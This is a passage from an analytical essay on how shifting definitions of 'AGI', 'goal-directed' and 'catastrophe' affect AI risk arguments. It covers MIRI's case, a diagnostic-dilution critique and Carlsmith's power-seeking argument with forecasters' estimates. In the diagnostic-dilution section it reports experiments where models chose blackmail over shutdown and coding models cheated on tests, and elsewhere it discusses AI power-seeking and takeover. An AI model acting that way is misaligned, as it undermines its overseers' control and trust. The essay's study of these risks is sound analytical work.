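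Müller and Cannon show that the literature uses both meanings of intelligence, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines superintelligence in general terms and intelligence in instrumental ones, but they don't show that the risk argument depends on shifting between them. Their main evidence against orthogonality for general intelligence is that people sometimes revise their goals on moral grounds. But people often fail to do so, and a few powerful machines that kept harmful goals would be enough to create a risk. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they may be wrong and think the risk is worth investigating.

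### The charge about "goal-directed"

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds a similar problem with the term "goal-directed". Grace outlines the basic case as starting from the premise that AI systems more capable than any person will probably be goal-directed. The case adds that the outcomes these systems pursue will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.

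One reason to expect goal-directed AI is that customers will pay for a system that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it. But the claim that most goals would be deadly relies on a stronger form of goal-directedness, such as utility maximisation, which means always choosing whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes. A utility maximiser has a use for almost any resource, so it can come into conflict with people even if its goal sounds harmless. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but they would be in conflict if there were too little energy for both projects.

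Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without maximising anything. For example, a household robot could run on a huge set of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might reliably tidy the house without looking for new ways to do so or trying to make itself more single-minded. If utility maximisers tend to do damage, customers have a reason to prefer pseudo-agents. Employers often make a similar choice when they prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

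The problem has the same structure as the worked example. The economic evidence supports the arrival of goal-directed machines in general, but the danger comes mainly from utility maximisers, a narrow class of them. Grace accepts that other evidence may favour the narrow class, since a machine with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent, which would bring it closer to maximising utility. She doubts that this always works, because a machine with circular preferences could correct one and still have circular preferences.

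In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers most of Grace's points, or that slightly restating the argument for AI risk removes them. Throughout, they use an undemanding definition of "goal-directed", under which a system only has to bring about some objective fairly reliably. They argue that people will build such systems because they want things done, and that the danger comes from how hard the objectives are. A system that reliably achieves something that all of humanity cannot has to find new methods, and they expect most of these to involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They admit that parts of this case rest on intuition.

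Grace shows a gap, since the economic reasons for expecting goal-directed AI don't establish that it would be the kind that is so dangerous. But she built her outline from conversations and general reading, so it doesn't show that any particular author equivocated. She claims only that it is unclear whether the meanings match, and she allows that somebody may be able to fill the gap. The reply fills it by keeping to one meaning, but it relies on the empirical claim that AI can't easily do very hard things by safe methods. Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

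### Charges about "AGI" and "catastrophe"

Critics have offered less evidence of equivocation on "AGI" itself. Klee, in *Definitions have consequences*, thinks that many people worry about AGI because the term can mean either a program that does many different things or a sentient being with godlike powers. On this view, they expect the program to be built and fear it as if it were the godlike being. Klee quotes nobody who argues this way, so the charge is only an assertion. The risk arguments also don't require such a being. Gubrud's AGI did not have to be conscious, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it is conscious.

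In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) document a similar pattern for other words. They argue that AI researchers and companies give familiar words modest technical meanings, benefit from the impression the familiar meanings create, and can fall back on the technical ones when challenged. For instance, "agent" ordinarily means someone who deliberates and may be morally responsible, while in AI it can mean any program that maps inputs to outputs.

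Their best evidence concerns "reasoning". The paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was actually reasoning. Its title nonetheless announced that the method "Elicits Reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues name "general intelligence" and "goal-directed behaviour" among many other terms with the same double character. They don't think anyone has to intend the effect, since a speaker can sincerely mean the technical sense while the audience hears the familiar one. (They call the technical senses narrow, but a definition of "agent" that asks so little of a program is a broad one.)

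The AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone* claims that worries about AGI and catastrophe "often conflate" what an AI system can do with how much power it has. An argument could make this mistake even if it used a single definition of AGI throughout. For example, a system able to run a mine has no power over any mine until somebody connects it to one, so a risk argument also needs a premise about what people will let AI control.

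The word for the outcome can also shift. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that an article by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. The paper proposes reserving "existential risk" for human extinction. If a quarter of the catastrophes in the worked example would kill everyone, the total risk of catastrophe would still be 6.6 percent, but the risk of extinction would be under 1.7 percent. A reader who took the words as synonyms would overestimate the risk of extinction fourfold. The wording in Bengio's article may be loose, but that doesn't by itself make his conclusion wrong.

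### Motte and bailey

Switching definitions is a mistake within a single argument, but a related pattern can run through a whole debate. People advance a bold claim they want to make, retreat under criticism to a modest one they can defend, and return to the bold one when the critics have gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after a type of medieval castle that had a pleasant but poorly defended enclosure, the bailey, and a dank but secure tower, the motte. The bailey stands for the bold claim and the motte for the modest one.

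Someone worried about AI might say that AGI will arrive by 2030 and that governments should therefore prepare for machines able to run a war. When challenged, they might reply that "AGI" only means a program that can attempt most tasks people put into words. A sceptic might say that AI poses no serious danger this decade but, when challenged, defend only the claim that no machine will do every human job by 2030.

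In a 2014 post on the blog Practical Ethics, Shackel explained that a motte and bailey is strictly a doctrine, meaning a set of claims, and so is neither a fallacy nor necessarily an equivocation. The sceptic in the example defends a different claim without changing the meaning of any word. A fallacy occurs when somebody offers evidence for the modest claim as though it supported the bold one. In the worked example, that would mean using the evidence for B to persuade people that AI will meet N.

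People can also have good reasons to move to a more modest claim. A forecaster might say, "My 90 percent was for B. For N I would say 30 percent, so I withdraw what I said about running a war." This is honest because the forecaster announces the change and stops relying on the bold claim. Holding both claims is also honest if each has its own evidence. In a motte and bailey, the person later returns to the bold claim without having answered the objection. To show the pattern, a critic therefore has to document both the retreat and the return. Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, calls AGI an "eschatological motte-and-bailey", but does so in a series of tweets without documenting the pattern.

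Shackel is especially critical of people who make a startling claim and later explain that they were using one of its words in a special sense. He thinks the philosopher Michel Foucault did this with "truth". The charge is harder to prove for "AGI" because, unlike "truth", it has no ordinary meaning that people roughly agree on, so a speaker who later says they meant a particular definition may be sincere.

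Several people can produce the same result without any of them being dishonest. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a post by a writer sympathetic to warnings about AI, discusses "hedge drift", in which a careful claim loses its qualifications as others repeat it. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 90 percent probability for B, and a newspaper reports that AGI is 90 percent likely. A reader has seen another expert's estimate that AGI, meaning N, has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The reader multiplies the two and gets an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, although neither expert switched definitions. This is easy to do because, as Toner observes, the term "AGI" makes some people think of one thing and others of something totally different.

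Shackel thinks it fair to criticise a group when some members advance the bold claim and others defend the modest one, because the members share a doctrine. The forecaster and the other expert may share only the word "AGI", so the same criticism may not be fair to them.

The post's main concern is policy. It quotes the analyst Dean Ball, who objected that a public statement against building superintelligence was a "prelude" to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology, a step that lacked consensus. His objection is a prediction about how campaigners will use people's agreement, so the statement's wording can't prove it. The post describes the concern as reasonable and advises campaigners to be open about any larger proposal they have in mind when they ask people to endorse a simple claim. It credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against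 building superintelligence, with mostly doing so, for example by saying that countries should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres.

### A test for any risk argument

To find out whether a risk argument switches definitions, replace "AGI" with its full definition in every premise. Take this argument:

- AGI will probably exist by 2030.
- AGI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

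If the evidence for the arrival premise is about chatbots and the evidence for the hazard premise comes from Gubrud's scenario, the argument becomes:

- By 2030 there will probably be a program that can attempt most tasks people put into words.
- Machines that can replace people throughout industry and war would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

The two premises are now plainly about different things. The author can either add a premise about how likely the program is to lead to the machines, or re-estimate both probabilities using one definition. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI avoids the problem by stating the relevant abilities in its premises.

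The same substitution works for "intelligence", "goal-directed" and "catastrophe", and Müller and Cannon's small letters were a version of it. It works less well if the definition is vague. A phrase such as "most tasks" can mean different things in the arrival and hazard premises, so the author has to say which tasks.

Reassuring arguments also need their definitions written out. "AGI is decades away, and the AGI we have has caused no catastrophe" contradicts itself if AGI means the same thing throughout. A clearer version might be "Machines that can do every human job are decades away, and chatbots have caused no catastrophe". Both claims could be true, but neither covers the systems that people might build between chatbots and those machines.

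## The case for a broad definition

A warning about one kind of machine is of little use if developers build a different kind that is just as dangerous. People who favour broad definitions of advanced AI usually want their warnings to cover whatever developers end up building, so they leave guesses about its design out of the definition.

### Leaving the design open

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Few systems would meet the definition because it requires so much ability, but it places no requirement on how they work. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can,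 because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

The rest of his paper illustrates the risk of being more specific. Bostrom considered how to build such a machine by imitating the brain, and wrote that backpropagation, a method of training artificial neural networks, worked for fairly small networks but did not scale well. Developers have since used backpropagation to train the largest language models. A warning restricted to machines that learn as brains do would not have covered these models, but his definition would include any successors that became capable enough.

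### Defining AI by its effect

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI", which it defined by its effect on society. He meant it to be "a more inclusive term" than AGI or superintelligence, and gave two reasons for wanting one.

His first reason was that AI could have effects on this scale, and pose risks worth attention, without having many human abilities. A system might speed up science enormously by reading the literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, yet be unable to do most jobs. Another might make mass surveillance far cheaper. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar point, that terms such as AGI imply people should worry mainly about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general.

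The second reason concerned the forecast. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, partly because he saw many possible paths to it, some of which did not involve reproducing most of what the brain does. He also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10 percent chance by 2024 of machines that could carry out most human professions. Almost any such machine would be transformative, so a probability for the more demanding concept works as a rough minimum for the broader one. (He gave the survey little weight, since he suspected that people had answered off the cuff.)

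If AI is defined by its effect, any system that qualifies will have a large effect, but that effect could be good or bad. The definition therefore makes the arrival premise of a risk argument easier to defend but does not support the hazard premise, which Karnofsky left for later posts. It also makes a qualifying system hard to recognise before it has changed the world. For this reason, he added a more detailed version. One way a system could meet it was by being able to do the work that earned over half of the world's wages in 2016, unaided and at a similar cost. He admitted that this version was still "far from precise" and that neither version strictly implied the other.

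### Arguing from what a capable system must be like

Bostrom and Karnofsky used broad definitions mainly to specify their subject. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* argues from a broad description that superintelligent AI would be dangerous.

AI companies want systems that can complete long and complex projects. Obstacles keep disrupting plans, so a system that reliably finishes such projects must be good at adapting to them and must keep pursuing the same outcome. MIRI concludes that solving problems over a long period "is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Such behavior doesn't require feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish has neither, but it keeps adjusting its moves to pursue a win, whatever its opponent does.

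*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, an earlier post that makes the same argument, explains this sense of "wanting" with the example of a blender. Nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples, people might start to describe it as having a goal, whatever was going on inside it.

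MIRI then argues that people can be obstacles too, because someone who switches a system off or changes its goal makes it less likely to achieve the goal it has. Resources and control over the future would help with almost any goal, so MIRI expects a superintelligence to seek both unless its developers have given it the right goals, which MIRI thinks they don't know how to do. MIRI predicts this behaviour without predicting the goals themselves. It compares guessing the goals to predicting, before humans evolved, that they would prefer ice cream frozen rather than melted.

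MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review of the book explains that they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, what technology it will use or how it would defeat people, which are "hard calls". They think the outcome is an "easy call", just as an ice cube in a glass of water will melt even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. A passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* gives the example of a lottery, where nobody knows which numbers will win but someone who buys one ticket can be almost sure of losing.

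These comparisons show that a person can know an outcome without knowing the path to it, but not that superintelligence is such a case. People have watched ice melt many times and can calculate the odds of a lottery, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. The prediction about superintelligence is therefore easy only to the extent that the argument about goals and obstacles is strong.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't worry much about definitions, for a similar reason. In a note that Adler quotes, they observe that a person in a burning forest can't escape by defining "fire" to include only man-made fires. They are right that the choice of words doesn't change the danger. But a government that wants to act before anyone builds a dangerous machine can't yet see the danger, as the person in the forest can, so it needs a description of which machines to look for.

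### The precautionary argument

A more modest argument for a broad definition is only that AI could go badly wrong, and that this is reason enough to prepare. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* starts from the premise that AI will probably change every aspect of life faster and more dramatically than anything since our species began. It adds that rapid change is hard to steer, especially when the technology is new and powerful groups want different things, and concludes that the change might be extremely bad for people.

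The argument leaves open whether the danger would come from a power-seeking machine, a war or something nobody has thought of. Its author thinks many arguments about extinction assume far too much, and that this can make people less safe. People may pay less attention to the real danger if it doesn't match the scenario in a popular argument.

Each detail in a scenario is another way for it to be wrong. Suppose a story about an AI disaster has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A critic who shows that one step is unlikely has shown that the whole story is unlikely, but the disaster could still happen in some other way.

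A broad warning is enough to act on when one measure would work against many scenarios. Imagine three kinds of AI disaster, at most one of which will happen, each with a 10 percent chance and each costing $10 million. A general measure that would prevent any of the three reduces the expected loss by $3 million, so it is worth buying for $2 million. A measure that works against only one reduces the expected loss by $1 million, so it isn't worth $2 million. The buyer of the general measure doesn't need to know which disaster will happen, but if no such measure existed, the buyer would need a more specific forecast.

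The simple argument supports general preparations, such as governments that can respond sensibly to surprises, a better understanding of the technology, peace and the rule of law. Most of these would be worth having even if AI were harmless. That is fortunate, because the argument's conclusion, that AI could be disastrous, is very weak. It is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion.

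Measures with large downsides need a stronger claim. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, which would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI. Someone deciding whether to support this needs at least a rough probability of disaster, though it needn't be high. Adler is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, but thinks that even a 1 or 2 percent chance of everyone dying is far too much to tolerate if people can do anything about it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response, and they need the argument from goals and obstacles to defend a figure that high.

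### Diagnostic dilution

The main objection to that argument is that it leaves out information. *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opens with an absurd example. The author is about to meet someone and wonders how many children they have. The number is certainly a non-negative 32-bit integer, a type of whole number used by computers that can run into the billions. Almost all such integers are greater than a million, so by this reasoning the person probably has more than a million children.

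Diagnostic dilution, as the author calls it, is the mistake of replacing a specific description with a weaker one that follows from it, and then drawing a conclusion from the weaker one. Someone who wants to know the probability of A given X notices that X implies Y, and works out the probability of A given Y instead. Anyone who knows X already knows Y, so dropping X can only lose information.

Sometimes the loss of detail is harmless. "Bob is a doctor, so he can prescribe medicines, so he can probably prescribe Ozempic" reaches a true conclusion. If Bob is a vet, he can also prescribe medicines, but the conclusion is false, and only someone who had forgotten that Bob is a vet would draw it.

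The post applies this to what its author admits is a caricature of MIRI's argument:

- An AI builds football stadiums without human help.
- It will therefore show a lot of goal-directed behaviour.
- Systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate agents that threaten them.
- So the AI will probably try to eliminate agents that threaten it.

The second line is plausible because we can imagine what building a stadium involves. The AI would have to cope with unreliable suppliers, negotiate over planning permission and put essentials such as seats first in its budget. If we check the last line the same way, we find nothing in the job that requires eliminating anybody. The conclusion seems to follow only because the third line switches from building a stadium to goal-directed systems in general.

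This differs from switching definitions because the stadium builder does belong to the wider class. The error is assuming it resembles the rest of the class.

The author suggests two ways to repair the argument. One is to imagine an AI that has to build stadiums while under cyber, legal or military attack, and so must deal with threats to succeed. The author considers this a legitimate worry because many people hope to use AI to gain power over other countries. Even so, an AI could fight off hackers and still obey the authorities.

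The other repair is the hypothesis that a sufficiently smart AI that learns some goal-directed behaviour in training will also learn the rest, including the dangerous parts. The author doubts this because developers could make a stadium-building AI by combining several systems that had each worked well on smaller projects, or could train it in an accurate simulation and watch what it did. The AI would not need a general drive to remove threats in either case.

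The evidence in the post is mixed. In experiments by the AI company Anthropic, models told to put their goal above everything else fairly often chose blackmail over being shut down. Coding models also sometimes cheated on tests of their code, as if passing were their goal. But the author had never seen a coding model persuade a user to ask for something easier, which would have served the same goal. This is one user's experience with 2025 models, and developers have since built agents that work alone for much longer.

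### Is a football stadium a fair example?

One commenter objected that stadiums are too easy. People already know how to build them, so they can divide the job into familiar parts and check each one. They couldn't do this if they asked an AI to eliminate all diseases. They would have to let it create further AI systems for tasks nobody had foreseen, or train it in the real world because no simulation would be good enough. In either case, they would know much less about how it would behave.

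The author replied that curing diseases would take a lot of excellent science, negotiation and project management, but would still not require eliminating threatening agents. The author agreed that the commenter's other example, liberating the people of North Korea, was riskier.

Another commenter pointed out that building a stadium has an end point, whereas an AI that wanted to earn the greatest possible income from running one would never be finished, and more power would always help it. It might try to make its tickets the standard currency. The same commenter noted that the caricature leaves out MIRI's separate argument that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals. The author answered that the example assumes only that the AI builds stadiums, not that it has a goal of doing so. MIRI has to show that an AI that completes long tasks must have the kind of goal that leads to disaster.

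The commenters have the stronger argument about the example, since the systems that worry MIRI would be far more capable than a stadium builder. But they defend MIRI's conclusion by assuming that the AI's task is too hard for people to check or that its goal has no end point. Each assumption narrows the class of systems that the conclusion covers, and someone has to show that the AI people build will belong to that class.

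### When a wider description misleads

The commenter who raised the point about end points also worked out how unusual a case has to be before a wider description misleads badly. Let X be a specific kind of case that lies entirely within a wider class Y, and let A be what we expect of Y. By the definition of conditional probability:

P(not-A | X) = P(not-A and X) / P(X)

P(X | Y) = P(X) / P(Y)

Multiplying the two cancels P(X):

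P(not-A | X) × P(X | Y) = P(not-A and X) / P(Y)

Every case of X is also a case of Y, so the right-hand side can't be more than P(not-A | Y). Dividing by P(not-A | X) gives the bound:

P(X | Y) ≤ P(not-A | Y) / P(not-A | X)

The commenter's example is a tiger in a back garden. A householder reports it, but the animal-control staff hear only of "a feline", so they expect something harmless. Here X is a tiger, Y is a feline and A is "the animal is harmless". Suppose all tigers are dangerous, but only one in a thousand of the felines the staff deal with is. By the bound, at most one in a thousand of those felines is a tiger. The word "feline" misleads the staff badly, but only because tigers are so rare among their cases. If half of the felines were tigers, the staff would bring a tranquilliser gun whenever they heard "feline".

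Suppose 99 percent of goal-directed AI systems would try to eliminate agents that threaten them, but an AI stadium builder has a 90 percent chance of not trying. Stadium builders can then make up at most 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1 percent, of goal-directed systems. The commenter doubted that the relevant systems were so unusual, because a system that completes long tasks is the standard example of a goal-directed one.

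The author answered that systems that do any particular long task are a tiny part of the class of all goal-directed agents, so the condition is very easy to meet. The commenter replied that X was meant to cover every system that does any long task. If such systems were half of all goal-directed agents, the bound would allow at most 2 percent of them (0.01 / 0.5) to leave threatening agents alone.

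The author's answer shows only that the wider description could be badly wrong about stadium builders. One particular house cat is also a tiny part of the class of felines, and the staff would be right to expect it to be harmless. The commenter's reply has a different weakness, because the bound holds only if every probability in it comes from the same distribution. As the author points out, the idea that goal-directed agents eliminate threats comes from imagining all sorts of possible agents. Developers choose which systems to make and keep. Those systems could be very unusual among possible systems, even if half of all possible systems can do long tasks.

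The example about children has the same flaw. It treats every 32-bit integer as equally likely, but another commenter noted that most numbers that programs store in this form are small. MIRI's statement that most possible goals would be very bad for people raises the same problem. A count of possible goals gives the chance of a bad one only if training is about equally likely to produce each one.

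MIRI has a separate reason to expect bad goals. It argues that training tends to produce unpredictable stand-ins for the goal that developers intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food instead of a desire for good nutrition. This empirical claim about training may be right, but it doesn't follow from a broad description of what a superintelligence can do.

### Which conclusions survive

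If a conclusion is true of everything in a broad class, it applies to any specific system in that class. For example, if no system can finish long projects in a changing world without adapting to obstacles, then a system that builds stadiums must adapt to obstacles. A broad definition also suits the precautionary argument, which requires only that some AI could be disastrous. Widening the class can't make that claim less probable.

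Applying a conclusion about most of a class to a particular system requires assuming that the system isn't unusual in some way that matters. The same is true of MIRI's inference from an AI adapting to obstacles to an AI removing people. A reader's review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* describes how this inference could fail. An AI might want to finish its task but want even more to act with integrity, as some people do. Its persistence might also take a form that never makes turning on its developers seem attractive. Or people might decide not to build systems that pursue long projects without a human in the loop.

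Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three open questions behind the book's conclusion: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. A definition can appear to settle the second question. On the book's website, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* describes superintelligent AI as vastly more intelligent than humans, and adds the assumption that people couldn't compete with it in any area of practical importance. Under that assumption, humanity would lose any conflict with a superintelligence almost by definition, but it is harder to show that developers will build one. The same page says that AI wouldn't have to be that smart to cause human extinction. If so, the warning covers more systems, but anyone making it has to show that the weaker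 ones could defeat humanity.

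## The case for a precise definition

A claim as weak as "AI could be disastrous" is almost impossible to refute. People who favour precise definitions want claims that could turn out to be wrong, because, as Popper argued, people learn more when such a claim survives testing. Precise terms also help people find out which part of the argument about AI risk they disagree on.

A precise definition need not be narrow, but specifying which systems are dangerous usually means leaving others out.

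### A risk argument with its terms defined

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a case for AI risk that doesn't rely on the term "AGI". He noted that people sometimes use it to mean little more than "you know, the big AI thing". His argument is about systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
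- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it produces the plan to further some objective.

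The last two properties matter because people usually expect AI to seek power on the grounds that power helps with almost any goal. This reasoning applies only to systems that plan and understand that power is useful. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

His argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. He chose 2070 as the deadline because many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, asked others to review the argument, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their responses. The table compares Carlsmith's original probabilities with those of the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the 2023 medians of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting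 records.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 58% |
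| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | **5%** | **44%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **65%** | **1%** |

Carlsmith's product is:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

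He defined an existential catastrophe as an event, not necessarily extinction, that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He warned that his numbers were unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, their product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He gave no new figures for the premises in his note about the change, so readers can't tell from it which ones he had come to find more likely.

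### Finding the disagreement

The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree more about the premises than their overall estimates of 1 percent and 5 percent suggest. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42 percent for the superforecasters and 21 percent for Carlsmith, so they were twice as confident as he was that the conditions for trouble would arise. For the last three, the product is 0.5 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for Carlsmith. The superforecasters mostly expected people to contain the problem, and many doubted that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers that last question partly ethical, and skill at forecasting may not help to answer it.

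Two sceptical reviewers also had different reasons for doubt. The philosopher David Wallace gave only a 10 percent chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070. David Thorstad, another philosopher, put that chance at 75 percent, but gave only a 0.1 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. News of fast progress in AI should therefore raise Wallace's estimate of the risk much more than Thorstad's.

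The most pessimistic response came from MIRI's Nate Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a shorter version of the argument with three premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| The systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity, causing an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
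| **Product** | **5%** | **77%** |

Soares's probability that unsafe systems would cause a catastrophe is almost five times Carlsmith's, while his probability that the systems will be feasible is only 1.3 times as high. They therefore disagree mainly about what happens after people can build the systems.

Some of the gap may still come from definitions. Soares said he was using his own concept of a worrying AI, one that could reason long and deeply enough to do things like design deadly nanomachines. He thought "agentic planning" was a much weaker requirement than Carlsmith did, and suspected that the systems he had in mind were scarier. One of the superforecasters gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. Carlsmith listed unclear concepts of planning and agency among the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

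Reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would also do little to refute the argument, because Carlsmith thought that outcome most likely. Evidence about individual premises could arrive much sooner. For example, if many systems with all three properties worked for years and none sought power in unintended ways, the premise about how hard safe systems are to build would look much weaker.

### What the definition gains and costs

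Carlsmith's definition requires planning and strategic awareness, which strengthens the hazard premise. If such systems are feasible, his remaining premises imply a risk of about 8 percent (0.051 / 0.65). A definition that required only advanced capability would also include systems that do brilliant science without pursuing any objective. The reason for expecting AI to seek power wouldn't apply to them, so they would probably lower the average risk.

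The drawback of a precise definition is that it makes the arrival premise less probable. Carlsmith assumed that people would want to automate powerful tasks, but they might do so with collections of specialised programs that don't plan or understand power. This is the main reason he gave the incentives premise 80 percent rather than nearly 100. Combined with his 65 percent chance that the systems are feasible, this gives a 52 percent chance that they are both feasible and worth building.

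In another respect his definition is broad, because a system needs to excel at only some powerful tasks, whereas HLMI has to do every task. The superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that Carlsmith's systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40 percent chance that AGI, which a separate question defined differently, would exist by then. Carlsmith deliberately included some systems that might not be very threatening, because he wanted a level of ability that the danger requires and doubted that any threshold could be both necessary and sufficient for it.

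### A score for AGI

Carlsmith left "advanced capability" imprecise and invited readers to substitute a stricter standard. *A Definition of AGI* tries to make general ability measurable. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts that paper's list of abilities with the vaguer requirement that AGI do "a wide range" of tasks.

The paper starts by informally defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them. To decide which abilities count, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test results tend to go together. The paper draws ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each 10 percent of the total score.

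The points for each ability are divided among its parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. Physical skills earn no points. A system with all 100 points is AGI. This bar is higher than "well-educated" may suggest, because a full score requires mastery of everything on the list.

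The paper scores two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
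| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points but still couldn't store new long-term memories. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website listed only these two models, so the more capable models of 2026 had no official scores.

### How the weights change the total

The paper says that its equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Suppose someone cares most about academic skills and gives knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20 percent each, leaving 40 percent for the other seven abilities. GPT-5 has 90, 100 and 100 percent of the points for the academic skills and an average of 40 percent for the rest, so its score is:

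0.2 × (90 + 100 + 100) + 0.4 × 40 = 74

Someone else might think that a system unable to remember anything new is hardly intelligent, and give long-term memory storage 40 percent. GPT-5 averages 63.3 percent on the other nine abilities, so its score is:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 63.3 = 38

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27 | 57 |
| More for academic skills | 41 | 74 |
| More for memory storage | 18 | 38 |

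The same test results can therefore put GPT-5 about three-quarters of the way to AGI or well under half. But the weights don't affect which systems count as AGI. As long as every ability has some weight, a system scores 100 if it has full marks for all of them and less otherwise.

The weights would matter if the pass mark were lower, such as 90. A system that was perfect except for having no long-term memory storage would pass with a score of 90 under equal weights, but would score 60 if memory storage counted for 40 percent. The paper warns that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommends reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

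*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the ten scores but averages them so that weak abilities count for more. Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another. The ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. The measure combines a range of averages, from the harmonic mean to the ordinary one. GPT-5 scores 24 percent on this measure, compared with 58 percent by the paper's ordinary average. The paper points out that 24 percent is closer to the model's results on a set of abstract visual puzzles, but those puzzles test only some of the ten abilities.

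### Levels instead of a single line

With a single threshold, a system that narrowly misses it is classed with one that is nowhere near. The Levels of AGI scale, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, has a series of thresholds instead. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scale to the standard levels of automation for cars. Each level can have its own tests and risk warnings.

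| Grade | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or slightly better |
| Competent | At least as good as 50 percent of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least as good as 90 percent of skilled adults |
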